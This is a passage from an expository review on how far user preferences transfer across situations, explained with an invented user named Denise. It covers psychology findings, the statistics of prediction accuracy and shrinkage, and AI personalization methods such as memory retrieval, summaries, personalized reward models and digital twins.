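Values may predict behavior poorly because the same value can lead to different actions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide £10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A person who cares about fairness might share money in the dictator game but refuse a stingy offer in the ultimatum game, leaving both players with nothing. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did find that people who accepted offers in the ultimatum game tended to give less in other games. But about as many people refused an equal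 split as refused the other offers, which a sense of fairness can't explain. Some of them may have misunderstood the game.

Broad traits have a similar problem. In Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiments, more conscientious students donated slightly less in the square but were slightly more interested in volunteering. Both correlations were very small, but an assistant that assumed conscientious people are more helpful would have been wrong about the donations.

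Suppose Denise's profile says she puts her family first. She might buy cheap fares to save money for them and an expensive insurance plan to protect them. The value explains both purchases, but the assistant could not have predicted either without also knowing what she thinks each option would do for her family and what she would have to give up for it. The value still helps the assistant decide which consequences to check, such as whether a plan covers her husband's treatment.

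### Preferences that people construct when asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised a more basic difficulty. In experiments they published in 1971, people preferred one bet when they had to choose and the other when they had to name a price. Here is an invented example with two bets, each worth $9 on average:

- Bet A gives a 90 percent chance of $10.
- Bet B gives a 10 percent chance of $90.

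Denise chooses A because she will probably win something. Someone then asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet. She says $8 for A. For B, she starts from the $90 prize, reduces it because winning is unlikely, and stops at $15. She has priced B higher than A, even though she just chose A. If she acted on all these judgments, a trader could sell her B for $15, swap it for A and buy A back for $8, leaving her $7 poorer and without a bet.

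A fixed attitude toward risk can't produce both answers. A common explanation is that a choice draws attention to the chance of winning, while a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize. Slovic and Lichtenstein took such reversals as evidence that people often construct a preference as they answer. Denise might likewise choose one insurance plan when she compares two side by side, but name a higher monthly price for the one she turned down.

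Critics reply that unfamiliar gambles are a poor test, and that practice makes preferences more settled. The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people discover what they want through repeated choices with real consequences. The data from Bartels and colleagues fit this reply. People's answers in the two surveys correlated at 0.90 for smoking, 0.89 for drinking coffee and 0.82 for flossing, but at only 0.37 for a choice among unfamiliar gambles.

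But stability can also come from addiction or inertia, and it is easier to report a habit twice than to make the same new decision twice. Experience also doesn't always reveal a deeper preference. When 200 of McAuliffe and colleagues' participants played the games again, the general factor from their decisions no longer significantly predicted how they or their acquaintances described them. The researchers think experience had changed what the games measured, though the smaller sample also made a relationship harder to detect.

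Experience may also explain a result in Ubfal's survey, where the differences in patience between sugar, meat, plantains and money disappeared among traders. They may have treated sugar as something to sell, and so answered every question as if it were about money. If so, their preferences were consistent because they could exchange the goods for money, which Denise can't do with her health.

### Which preferences carry over best

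Patience carries over better than risk taking or generosity when researchers test it with similar questions about different goods, with an average correlation of 0.35. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures of risk taking, and most correlations between generosity games fall between 0.05 and 0.25. But patience may rank first only because the questions were so similar. The median correlation between patience about money and everyday behavior was 0.07, lower than the average of 0.14 between generosity games and behavior outside the laboratory.

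Correlations vary more within each type of preference than between types. For generosity, they range from 0.65 between two similar requests from a charity collector to 0.02 between donating and volunteering. For patience, they range from as much as 0.8 between household goods to as little as 0.06 between money and health. As with risk, the correlation between two choices depends more on how similar they are than on whether they involve the same type of preference.

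Tastes across media and broad values have no place in this ordering, because the studies of them don't provide comparable correlations.

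## Estimating how well preferences can transfer

To decide whether to act on what it knows about Denise, an assistant needs to know how often that knowledge would lead it to the right insurance plan. The correlations from psychology and economics can give a rough estimate. The estimate depends on two assumed numbers, so it is better for comparing kinds of tasks than for predicting how accurate a real assistant would be.

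### The ceiling on a single choice

This estimate assumes that people's responses in any two different kinds of situations correlate at 0.16. That is close to Newcomb's 0.14 for sociability at camp and to the average of 0.17 between measures of risk taking. It is below the 0.18 to 0.33 that Bauditz and colleagues cite for personality states in daily life. The Spearman-Brown formula gave a correlation of 0.79 between two averages of responses, each across 20 such situations. But Denise will pick only one plan, so the assistant has to predict a single response from an average.

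To find that correlation, scale every response to have a variance of 1. Each of the *k* responses in the average has a covariance of *r* with the new response, so the average does too. The variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the correlation:

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.16 and 20 situations, the correlation is 0.16 × 4.47 / √4.04, or 0.36. Five situations would give 0.28 and a hundred would give 0.39. The correlation never exceeds √*r*, which is 0.40, however many situations the assistant has data on.

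The ceiling exists because averaging removes noise from the assistant's record but not from the choice being predicted. Denise's general tendency accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in that choice, so even perfect knowledge of it would leave the other 84 percent unexplained. The ceiling would be 0.32 if we assumed an *r* of 0.10, and 0.55 if we assumed an *r* of 0.30.

### From correlation to accuracy

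Suppose Denise has to choose between two plans, and half of her colleagues would prefer each. If the forecast and people's actual leanings both follow a bell curve, this formula gives the share of people for whom the assistant picks the right plan:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The arcsine is in radians. *CL*, a statistics teaching note by Wuensch (2015), traces the formula to a 1994 article by Dunlap, who applied it to the heights of fathers and sons. Those heights correlate at 0.40, so a taller-than-average father has a 63 percent chance of having a taller-than-average son.

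The formula has a geometric explanation. We can draw the forecast and the actual leaning as two arrows from the center of a circle, separated by an angle whose cosine is *r*. People are spread evenly in all directions around the center. The forecast is wrong for anyone on the positive side of one arrow and the negative side of the other, and these people fill two opposite wedges of the circle. If *r* is zero, the arrows are at right angles and the wedges cover half the circle. If *r* is 0.40, the angle is about 66 degrees and the wedges cover 66/180 of the circle, or 37 percent.

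A correlation of 0.20 therefore gives an accuracy of 56 percent, and one of 0.40 gives 63 percent. Even at 0.40, an assistant with perfect knowledge of Denise's general tendency would get about 37 of every 100 such choices wrong, on average.

### New and familiar kinds of situations

The assistant can do better in a kind of situation it has already seen, because there it can also learn Denise's specific reaction. If stable specific reactions account for 25 percent of the variation (a more cautious figure than the 34 percent in the earlier invented example), 59 percent is left for error. Knowing both the general tendency and the specific reaction perfectly would then give a correlation of √(0.16 + 0.25), or 0.64, and an accuracy of 72 percent.

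The same assumptions give these results for an evenly split choice:

| What the assistant knows about the user | Correlation with the new choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |
| One choice in a different kind of situation | 0.16 | 55% |
| 20 choices, all in one different kind of situation | 0.24 | 58% |
| One choice in each of 20 different kinds of situations | 0.36 | 62% |
| The user's general tendency, perfectly | 0.40 | 63% |
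| One earlier choice in the same kind of situation | 0.41 | 63% |
| 20 earlier choices in the same kind of situation | 0.62 | 71% |
| The general tendency and the specific reaction, perfectly | 0.64 | 72% |

One earlier choice of health insurance would be about as useful as an unlimited record of everything else Denise does. A record of twenty flights would be much less useful, because they all come from one kind of situation.

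Real data can show whether the two assumed shares are reasonable. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* reports shares for anxiety and for the Big Five traits. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analyzed survey answers from 2,058 people who answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The shares below exclude the variation due to the average for each situation or question:

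| Data | General tendency | Specific reactions | Ceiling, new situation | Ceiling, familiar situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety questionnaires | 9% | 18% | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Big Five, Dutch and Italian students | 14% | 14% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Big Five, a second study of Dutch students | 23% | 23% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Repeated survey answers | 6% | 55% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Assumed here | 16% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.64 |

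The assumed shares are within the range of the data, but that range is wide. The survey's small general share needs some caution because the questions covered many subjects, and high answers to different questions had no particular connection. A person's average answer may therefore reflect how they use rating scales more than what they want. Still, the familiar situation has the higher ceiling in every row.

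### How far to move from the population default

Errors in the assistant's record lower all of these figures. Random error multiplies the correlation by the square root of the record's reliability. A perfect measure of Denise's general tendency would correlate with her new choice at 0.40, but a measure with a reliability of 0.70 would correlate at 0.33. With a reliability of 0.25, the average for behavioral tasks that measure risk taking, the correlation would be 0.20. The formula for *k* situations already allows for ordinary noise in each response, so this correction applies only to other errors, such as the assistant misreading a receipt.

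Writing notes about a person's preferences can introduce errors. In *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, Gupta (2026) gave two small language models either a shopper's 24 coat ratings or notes that a memory system had written from them. With the notes, the average error in predicting new ratings on a five-point scale rose from 1.07 to 1.16 for one model and from 0.91 to 1.06 for the other. More data can make up for random errors, but it can't correct an error that affects every entry, such as one caused by a company travel policy.

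Because the record is imperfect and only part of it carries over, the assistant should start from the population default and move only some of the way toward what the record suggests. Statisticians call this shrinkage. For a new kind of situation, the forecast is:

forecast = average for the situation + weight × (user's average − other people's average)

weight = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25/*m* + 0.59/*n*)

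Here the user's average comes from *n* observations spread evenly over *m* kinds of situations. The denominator is the variance of that average. The formula assumes that people differ from each other by similar amounts in old and new situations.

Suppose people average 60 for health insurance on the 100-point scale of how much protection they buy, and Denise averages 20 points below other people across 20 flights. The weight is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.0295), or 0.36, so her insurance forecast is about 7 points below average, at 53. If the 20 observations each came from a different kind of situation, the weight would be 0.79 and the forecast would be 44.

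A system can easily choose the wrong weight if its designers test it only on familiar tasks. To predict Denise's next flight, the assistant should also use her specific reaction to flights, which makes the weight 0.41 / 0.4395, or 0.93, and would put the forecast about 19 points below average. That weight is right for flights but more than twice as large as it should be for insurance, and testing only on flights would never reveal the error.

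Several recent systems use shrinkage within one type of task. *Undertone* (2026), which predicts how a person will rate images, starts from a model of the crowd. Each rating the person gives moves the prediction toward them, mostly in ways that other people are known to differ from one another. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) argues that every method for estimating one person's preferences from sparse data is a form of shrinkage.

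Without shrinkage, a personalized model can be less accurate than an ordinary one. This happened in tests of *Aplaud* (2026), a method for adapting a language model to each user, when the personalized model had only a tenth of each user's data. The benefit of shrinkage can be modest, though. For the 1,394 users in *PEBS* (2026), fitting a separate formula to each person cut the error in predicted scores by 7.0 percent compared with one formula for everybody. Shrinking those fits raised the improvement to 8.6 percent.

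### When most people want the same thing

The 63 percent figure applies only when people split evenly between two options. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) shows how much the cutoff matters, using a college admission test and a US military entrance test that correlate at 0.77. Among people who score above 22 on the admission test, 83 percent are in the top half on the military test, but only 43 percent are in the top fifth.

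Suppose 80 percent of employees prefer the generous insurance plan. An assistant that recommends it to everyone will be right 80 percent of the time without any information about individuals. If the assistant also has a forecast that correlates with people's leanings at 0.40, it should recommend the other plan only when the forecast implies that the user is more likely than not to prefer it. This happens for about 2 users in 100, and accuracy rises to only 80.2 percent. With a correlation of 0.64, the assistant would recommend the other plan to about 9 users in 100 and be right about 83 percent of the time.

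Predictions can therefore be highly accurate just by matching what almost everyone wants. This base-rate problem also affects how people judge each other. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* distinguishes normative accuracy, which comes from knowing what people are usually like, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing how a particular person differs from them. In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, first impressions followed the average personality profile with a weight of 0.64 and the person's own distinctive profile with a weight of only 0.12. For characteristics that are hard to observe, the weights were 0.85 and 0.08. It is sensible to rely more on the average when there is less to see, but this can make observers look more perceptive than they are.

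Ahn and colleagues found the same problem in language models that answer surveys on behalf of particular people. In one dataset, predicting the average answer for everyone scored 75.6 out of 100 for accuracy, while a model with a detailed description of each person scored 72.7. The model still seems to come close to the people's own consistency, since they scored 81.6 when they answered again. The average also beat the models in the other three datasets. After the researchers subtracted the average answer to each question, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers at only about 0.23.

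The models did use some information about individuals. When the researchers randomly reassigned one model's predictions to other participants, the small correlation almost disappeared. The models were older than today's best, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The test is still useful, because an assistant should beat the population default before anyone claims that it captures the user's individual preferences.

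A person's average answer can mislead in a similar way. Someone who gives almost every film four stars is easy to predict, even for an assistant that has no information about which films they like. Gupta checked for this by shuffling each user's past ratings among the items they had rated, which kept the user's average but removed the information about particular items. For coats, shuffling raised the error by 0.14 for one model and 0.21 for the other, so the models were using more than each user's average. They may have partly relied on which kinds of coats people generally like, so the test doesn't isolate individual taste. For films, the increases were 0.02 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance.

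The population default also suits some people better than others. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had language models read people's social media posts and complete a personality questionnaire as those people would. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait, and often gave people at the extremes scores too close to average. A low average error can therefore hide large errors for unusual users.

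An assistant may be able to learn whether Denise is one of them. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analyzed ratings of art, fashion and landscapes by the same 129 students. How much a personal model improved predictions of a student's ratings in one domain was unrelated to how much it improved them in another. But students whose tastes followed the majority's in one domain were somewhat more likely to do so in the others, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.29. So Denise's restaurant bookings might be of little use for predicting which insurance plan she would like, but still give a weak clue about whether the popular plan will suit her.

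### Where an assistant could beat these limits

The ceilings apply to an assistant that has to infer what Denise wants from her general tendency. If she tells it never to choose a deductible above $1,000, it doesn't need to make that inference. It still has to interpret the instruction correctly and notice if her circumstances have changed, but the correlation of 0.16 no longer limits it.

Predictions are also better for people with strong tendencies. The 63 percent is an average that includes many people near the middle, for whom the forecast is little better than a coin toss. If the assistant knew that someone's general tendency was two standard deviations above average, there would be an 81 percent chance that their response fell in the upper half. Only about one person in twenty is that far from average in either direction. Some strong values may also carry over much better than the assumptions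 allow. For example, someone who avoids pork for religious reasons will probably refuse it in restaurants, on planes and in hospitals.

Closely related tasks can have much higher correlations than 0.16. Among the Alcoa employees, choices of short-term and long-term disability insurance correlated at 0.59. If those choices met the formula's conditions, one would predict the other about 70 percent of the time. Ahn and colleagues found that a language model captured far more of people's specific reactions to ten policy questions than to other questions. The descriptions of the participants may have contained more relevant information about policies, or the model may have used that information better.

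In the same survey data, a simple statistical model learned how answers to earlier questions relate to answers to each new one, using data from other participants who had answered both. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.39, whereas predictions from a general tendency alone could reach at most 0.25. An assistant with many users could similarly learn which past choices go with particular insurance plans, instead of reducing each user to one average.

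It could also learn how much weight Denise gives particular features, such as the size of a possible loss, and apply those weights to the new choice. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* proposes this approach for situations a person has never faced, but notes that observers may describe a situation differently from how the person will see it. For instance, when different people rate the same person's personality, their agreement typically accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation.

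Brief exposure to the new situation can also help. The review describes a study in which students watched short videos of several instructors and rated their teaching. These ratings predicted which instructors each student would later find unusually effective in hour-long lectures. An assistant might show Denise what she would pay for the same operation under each plan and see how she reacts.

The limits also depend on what counts as a right answer. So far, the right answer has been what Denise would choose on the day, including the effects of haste and mood. Under the assumed shares, two of her choices in the same kind of situation would correlate at 0.41, so on an evenly split choice she would choose the same way both times about 63 percent of the time. If the aim is to match her settled preference instead, the maximum correlation for a new kind of situation rises to √(0.16 / 0.41), or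 0.62, which gives an accuracy of about 71 percent. But some of the variation counted as error may reflect a good reason that applies only this year, such as an operation she has just scheduled.

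## How AI systems represent a user

The estimates so far are for an assistant that combines its information about Denise as well as possible. Real systems work from a user model, which is whatever they store or compute to represent one user. It can be old conversations, a page of notes, a short list of numbers or a small addition to the language model itself. The format affects transfer because it determines how much of the original situation is kept with a preference.

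### Retrieved memories

One design stores a user's past interactions and looks some of them up for each request. When Denise asks about health plans, the system converts her request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the lists for her old conversations and bookings. It then copies the closest few records into the prompt, the text given to the language model, without changing the model itself.

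Retrieved records keep useful details, such as a fare's price and the trip's purpose. But a search for similar records tends to find ones on the same topic. Denise has no records about insurance, so the system could easily miss the extra hotel nights she buys before presentations, which are better evidence of how she handles large losses. Some systems therefore search in several steps. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) trains a model to do this by rewarding only its final answers. A second model gives each answer 0 to 2 points for every aspect the user wanted it to cover.

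A model may misuse the records in its prompt even when they are the right ones. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of earlier answers, with the user's choice in each pair labeled, and had the models predict the user's next choice. The researchers then swapped the labels, so that the prompt described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86 percent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models were using the pairs, which on one dataset had raised accuracy on the training data from 48 to 97 percent, but they may have relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. An assistant with this fault could learn that Denise often discusses nonrefundable fares but not whether she likes them.

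### Written summaries

A system can instead condense the record into a description of what the user wants. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, trained a model called AlignXplore+ to keep such a description up to date:

old summary + new choices → new summary

new summary + request → answer

To create training examples, the researchers had a language model write a summary that would help explain one of the user's later choices, without revealing which option the user had picked. They kept the summary only if a model that read it could predict the choice. In a further stage of training, the reward for each summary was the probability that another model assigned to the user's actual choice after reading it. Early summaries also received credit for the accuracy of later summaries that built on them.

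Denise could read and correct a summary like this, or take it to a different assistant. But a summary leaves things out, and Gupta's results with coat shoppers showed that notes can predict worse than the ratings they are based on. How useful the training reward is also depends on which choices it covers. If they are all flights to see friends, "takes the cheap fare" predicts them just as well as "takes the cheap fare when little is at stake", though only the longer version would help with choosing insurance.

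### Personalized reward models

A reward model gives each possible answer a score. An assistant can write several answers and send the one with the highest score, or developers can use the scores to train the assistant. An ordinary reward model has one set of scores for everybody. If some users want formal answers and others want casual ones, it may score both styles about equally and satisfy neither group. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe a common solution, which gives each user their own weights:

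score = *w*(user) · φ(request, answer)

Here φ is a list of features of the answer, such as how brief or formal it is, and *w* lists how much the user cares about each one. The dot means that the system multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The difference between two scores gives the probability of a choice:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

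Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent.

A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so the system only has to learn a few weights for each new user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed 10 to 20 comparisons to learn a user's weights. Their system picks each new pair of answers to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. However, the learned features have no names, and different combinations of features and weights can produce identical scores, so a designer can't simply look up how much Denise values brevity.

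An invented example with two named features shows how the fitting works. An answer gets 1 for brevity if it is short and 0 if it is long, and 1 for wording if it is plain and 0 if it is technical. Denise compares six pairs of work letters. Four pairs differ only in length, and she always picks the short letter. Two differ only in wording, and she always picks the plain one. The system looks for the weights that maximize:

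sum of log(chance of each choice she made) − ½ × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)

The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, the brevity weight would grow indefinitely, because Denise never chose a long letter. Under the penalty, the best brevity weight satisfies *w*₁ = 4 / (1 + e^*w*₁), which gives 1.04, and the best wording weight satisfies *w*₂ = 2 / (1 + e^*w*₂), which gives 0.67.

Denise then asks about the side effects of a medicine. A short, plain answer scores 1.04 + 0.67, or 1.71, while a long, plain one scores 0.67. The system estimates a 74 percent chance that she prefers the short answer and sends it. But Denise wants short answers at work and full explanations when she asks about her health.

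### Weights that depend on the situation

Suppose Denise compares six pairs of health answers, choosing the long answer in the four pairs that differ in length and the plain one in the other two. If the system fits a single *w* to all twelve comparisons, her opposite choices about length cancel and the brevity weight becomes zero. More comparisons in the same proportions would leave it at zero. By using a fixed *w*, the system assumes that each feature matters to Denise in the same way everywhere. It therefore represents her general tendencies and treats her reactions to specific situations as error.

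A system can instead learn *w*(user, situation), with different weights for different situations. This can express an if-then signature:

| Model | Brevity at work | Brevity in health advice | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| Separate weights for each situation | 1.04 | −1.04 | 0.67 in each |
| Separate weights for brevity only | 1.04 | −1.04 | 1.04 |

Separate weights fix the problem with length, but the estimates for wording become less certain because each uses only half the comparisons. Separating only the brevity weights avoids this, but the designer has to know in advance that brevity is the preference that varies. With eight features and five situations, full separation requires learning 40 weights instead of 8. In the tightest mathematical bound that Shenfeld and colleagues cite, the margin of error grows in proportion to the number of weights.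 That bound is too hard to compute, so they use a looser one in which the margin grows exponentially.

Separate weights also don't help in a situation the system has no data on. *Situation-Aware Approach to Improve Context-based Recommender System* (2013) represents a user as a set of situations, defined by place, time and company, each with its own preference. This set has no entry for Denise's first insurance plan, so the system would again need a feature that insurance shares with her earlier choices, such as the size of the possible loss.

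A fixed *w* could still represent a preference that changes with the situation, because the features depend on the request as well as the answer. For example, the network could learn a feature that is high for short answers about work and long answers about health. But it will probably learn such a feature only if many users share the pattern.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the weights depend on the request and on added context, such as an instruction. It learns several reward functions and a router that sets the weight of each. Suppose two functions start with equal weight, and one gave the user's actual choice a probability of 80 percent while the other gave it 40 percent. At one setting of the method, their target weights become two-thirds and one-third, and the router learns to produce similar weights in similar contexts. However, the router learns which weights usually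 suit a context and doesn't estimate separate weights for each user.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, observe that someone may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. For each request, their reward model reads a sample of the user's past comparisons and any stated wishes, then writes a description of what this user probably wants in this scenario. It turns the description into a list of weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. For Denise's question about side effects, it might give "explains every risk" a large weight and "brief" a small one.

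The researchers compared this approach with one that writes a single fixed description of each user. They used data from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, descriptions tailored to the request predicted 63.9 percent of choices, and fixed descriptions predicted 58.5 percent. This fits the idea that preferences depend on the situation, but the tailored method also adds explicit criteria, which may account for some of the gain. A language model can also predict that most people want thorough medical advice, so it could write a suitable list for Denise from the population default without having learned anything about her own signature.

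### Learning from other users

Most users provide too few comparisons to fit even a fixed *w* well, so recent methods borrow information from other people. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, call their method meta reward modeling. Every user starts from the same weights, and the system adjusts them in one or a few small steps:

user's weights = shared starting weights − step size × gradient of the user's prediction error

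The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. The less likely the model rated a choice, the more that choice changes the weights. During training, the system adjusts the weights using a tenth of a user's comparisons and tests them on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared features so that the same small adjustment works better for many users. It also gives extra importance to users whose choices it predicts badly.

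On PRISM, the method predicted 64.9 percent of choices, compared with 64.4 percent for a single model shared by all users. Fitting each user's weights separately gave 63.1 percent, so with this little data, it was worse than not personalizing at all. Accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of users was about 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is partly due to chance, because some users were bound to score low with so few test comparisons each.

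The variational reward factorization of Lee and colleagues also estimates how sure the system is. It places each user in a space of preferences as a bell curve, with a center for what the user seems to want and a variance for the uncertainty. Each comparison produces its own bell curve, and the system combines them:

combined center = sum of (center / variance) / sum of (1 / variance)

combined variance = 1 / sum of (1 / variance)

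More certain comparisons therefore count for more, and each new comparison reduces the variance. The space also contains several shared styles, which are bell curves too. The closer a user is to a style, the more weight the system gives to that style's reward function, so someone with three comparisons can benefit from what the system learned about a style from thousands of other people.

The combining formula has a drawback for people like Denise. Suppose one comparison puts her at +1 for brevity and another at −1, each with a variance of 1. The combined center is 0 and the combined variance is 0.5, so the system has become more certain of an average that is wrong in both situations. A later step can partly correct this. If the styles that make up a user's weights disagree about two answers, the system moves its prediction toward 50 percent:

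chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), where *z* = average lead / √(1 + π × variance of the leads / 8)

With an average lead of two points, the chance is 88 percent if the styles agree completely and 78 percent if their leads have a variance of 4. On PRISM, this method raised accuracy from 60.1 percent for a shared model to 61.8 percent. It improved the system's confidence estimates more, reducing the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions were right from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. A reliable estimate of uncertainty could also help an assistant decide when to ask the user a question.

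P-GenRM uses other users' data more directly. It groups similar users, scores an answer several times using the user's own history, and adds scores based on the histories of similar users. Accuracy on PRISM rose from 65.3 to 68.1 percent with 16 scores from the user's history and 8 from similar users. It fell to 64.6 percent with 16 of each and was 57.7 percent with 8 from similar users alone, so scores from similar users seem to help only when a small number are added to the user's own.

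These gains are small, and some of what looks like personalization may be better knowledge of people in general. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting each user's weights into a part that everybody shares and a personal deviation. It found no reliable benefit from the personal part on PRISM or a second large dataset. On the second dataset, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method did detect strong personal preferences planted in artificial data, but it may miss preferences that are weaker or that the features don't capture. Because each user's deviation was fixed, preferences that reverse between situations could also have canceled out.

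The same researchers found a formatting error in the public code for LoRe, an earlier method of this kind. The code left brackets and quotation marks around rejected answers but not around chosen ones, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98 percent to 59 percent.

### User-specific model weights

Engineers also use the word "weights" for the billions of numbers inside a language model, and a system can store a user's preferences as a small change to them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) gives the formula for one layer of the model:

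output = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

The layer's input is *x*, and *W*₀ is a large table of numbers that stays the same for everyone. *B* and *A* are two thin tables that belong to the user. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* and *A* of width 8 together contain 65,536. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, to make the model better at reproducing the user's past behavior. When the system answers Denise, it loads her tables and needs no notes about her in the prompt.

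Training separate tables for millions of users is slow. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, can generate these tables directly from a user's history. *WASP* (2026) trains a hypernetwork by testing how well the language model performs with the tables it generates. The *B* tables start at zero, so at first every user gets the unmodified model.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues use a simpler update for their personalized reward model. For each past comparison, they change one table in some of the model's layers:

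new table = old table + step size × *v* × (*k*₁ − *k*₂)ᵀ

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and *v* is a direction associated with higher scores. The superscript T means that the product is a table rather than a single number. The update raises a new answer's score if that answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels reverses the update, so it always depends on which answer the user preferred. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative.

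This kind of user model is hard to inspect. Denise could delete "likes short answers" from a written summary, but she couldn't find the same preference among 65,536 numbers. A preference learned in one situation may also spread too far. If the model represents a short letter and a short medical answer in similar ways, an update based on the letter will make short medical answers score higher too.

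*Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines these designs. The system puts a written summary of the user's stable preferences in the prompt, along with learned codes for how people usually communicate in the new domain. It also adjusts LoRA tables using a few examples from that domain. A penalty, which is another form of shrinkage, keeps the tables near a shared starting point. If the model is equally uncertain in both cases, the penalty is ten times as strong with one example as with ten.

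### New users and new tasks

Developers often report that a method "generalizes", but this can mean that it works for new people or that it works for the same person on a new kind of task:

| | Familiar kind of task | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| **Known user** | Denise's next flight | Denise's first insurance plan |
| **New user** | A colleague's next flight, after a few of his flights | The colleague's first insurance plan, after a few of his flights |

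Most of these evaluations cover only familiar tasks. Cai and colleagues assigned half the people in their data to a group of "unseen" users, but they split each person's comparisons evenly between learning and testing. An unseen user was therefore a new person whose test questions came from the same source as the learning examples. A fixed *w* that captures Denise's taste in work letters would do well on such a test, even if it always led to the wrong kind of health advice for her.

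Tests with "out-of-domain" in their name may also fail to show whether a person's taste in one domain predicts their taste in another. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) trained a system on Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews of CDs and vinyl records, but the test users were new and the system could read their own histories. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes its results in other domains as transfer of the modeling procedure, meaning that the system had learned how to work out a person's tastes from a history. That ability is valuable for an assistant with many users.

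To test that, researchers have to hide a whole domain of each person's choices, build the user model from the other domains, and then predict the hidden choices. Wang, Han and colleagues come closer to this than most because they test known users in unseen domains separately from users with no history. Every method in their main comparison did worse in the unseen domains. But they gave each method five examples of what the user wanted in the new domain, while Denise's assistant has no examples of her insurance choices.

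## Tests of AI predictions on new tasks

Few researchers have tested transfer with real people, partly because the same people have to come back for a new task. In these few tests with real people, information about other parts of their lives has improved predictions only slightly. Tests with invented or partly invented users have produced much better results.

### Digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of Americans who had spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Each twin was a language model given one person's answers in its prompt and asked to respond as that person. The researchers then invited the same people to 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164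 outcomes, including how willing people were to share an article and how likely they were to apply for a job.

The researchers calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also correlated people's answers with the predictions for each outcome:

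| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model with no personal information still had a small positive correlation because some studies showed different people different versions of a question.

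The full set of answers raised the correlation by about a third over demographics alone, but the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their full twins might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is wrong by one point, but the full twins get the order right. The right order helps a researcher who wants to know which person feels less in control, but an assistant choosing an insurance plan for Denise also needs the right level.

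Correlations this low can't improve accuracy much. If predictions are well scaled and everything follows a bell curve, a correlation of *r* reduces the typical error to √(1 − *r*²) of what it would be with no information about individuals. Raising *r* from 0.145 to 0.197 cuts the error by about 1 percent. The average error with demographics alone was 0.254, so accuracy would rise by about 0.002, which matches the difference in the table. Even a correlation of 0.40 would raise accuracy only to about 0.765.

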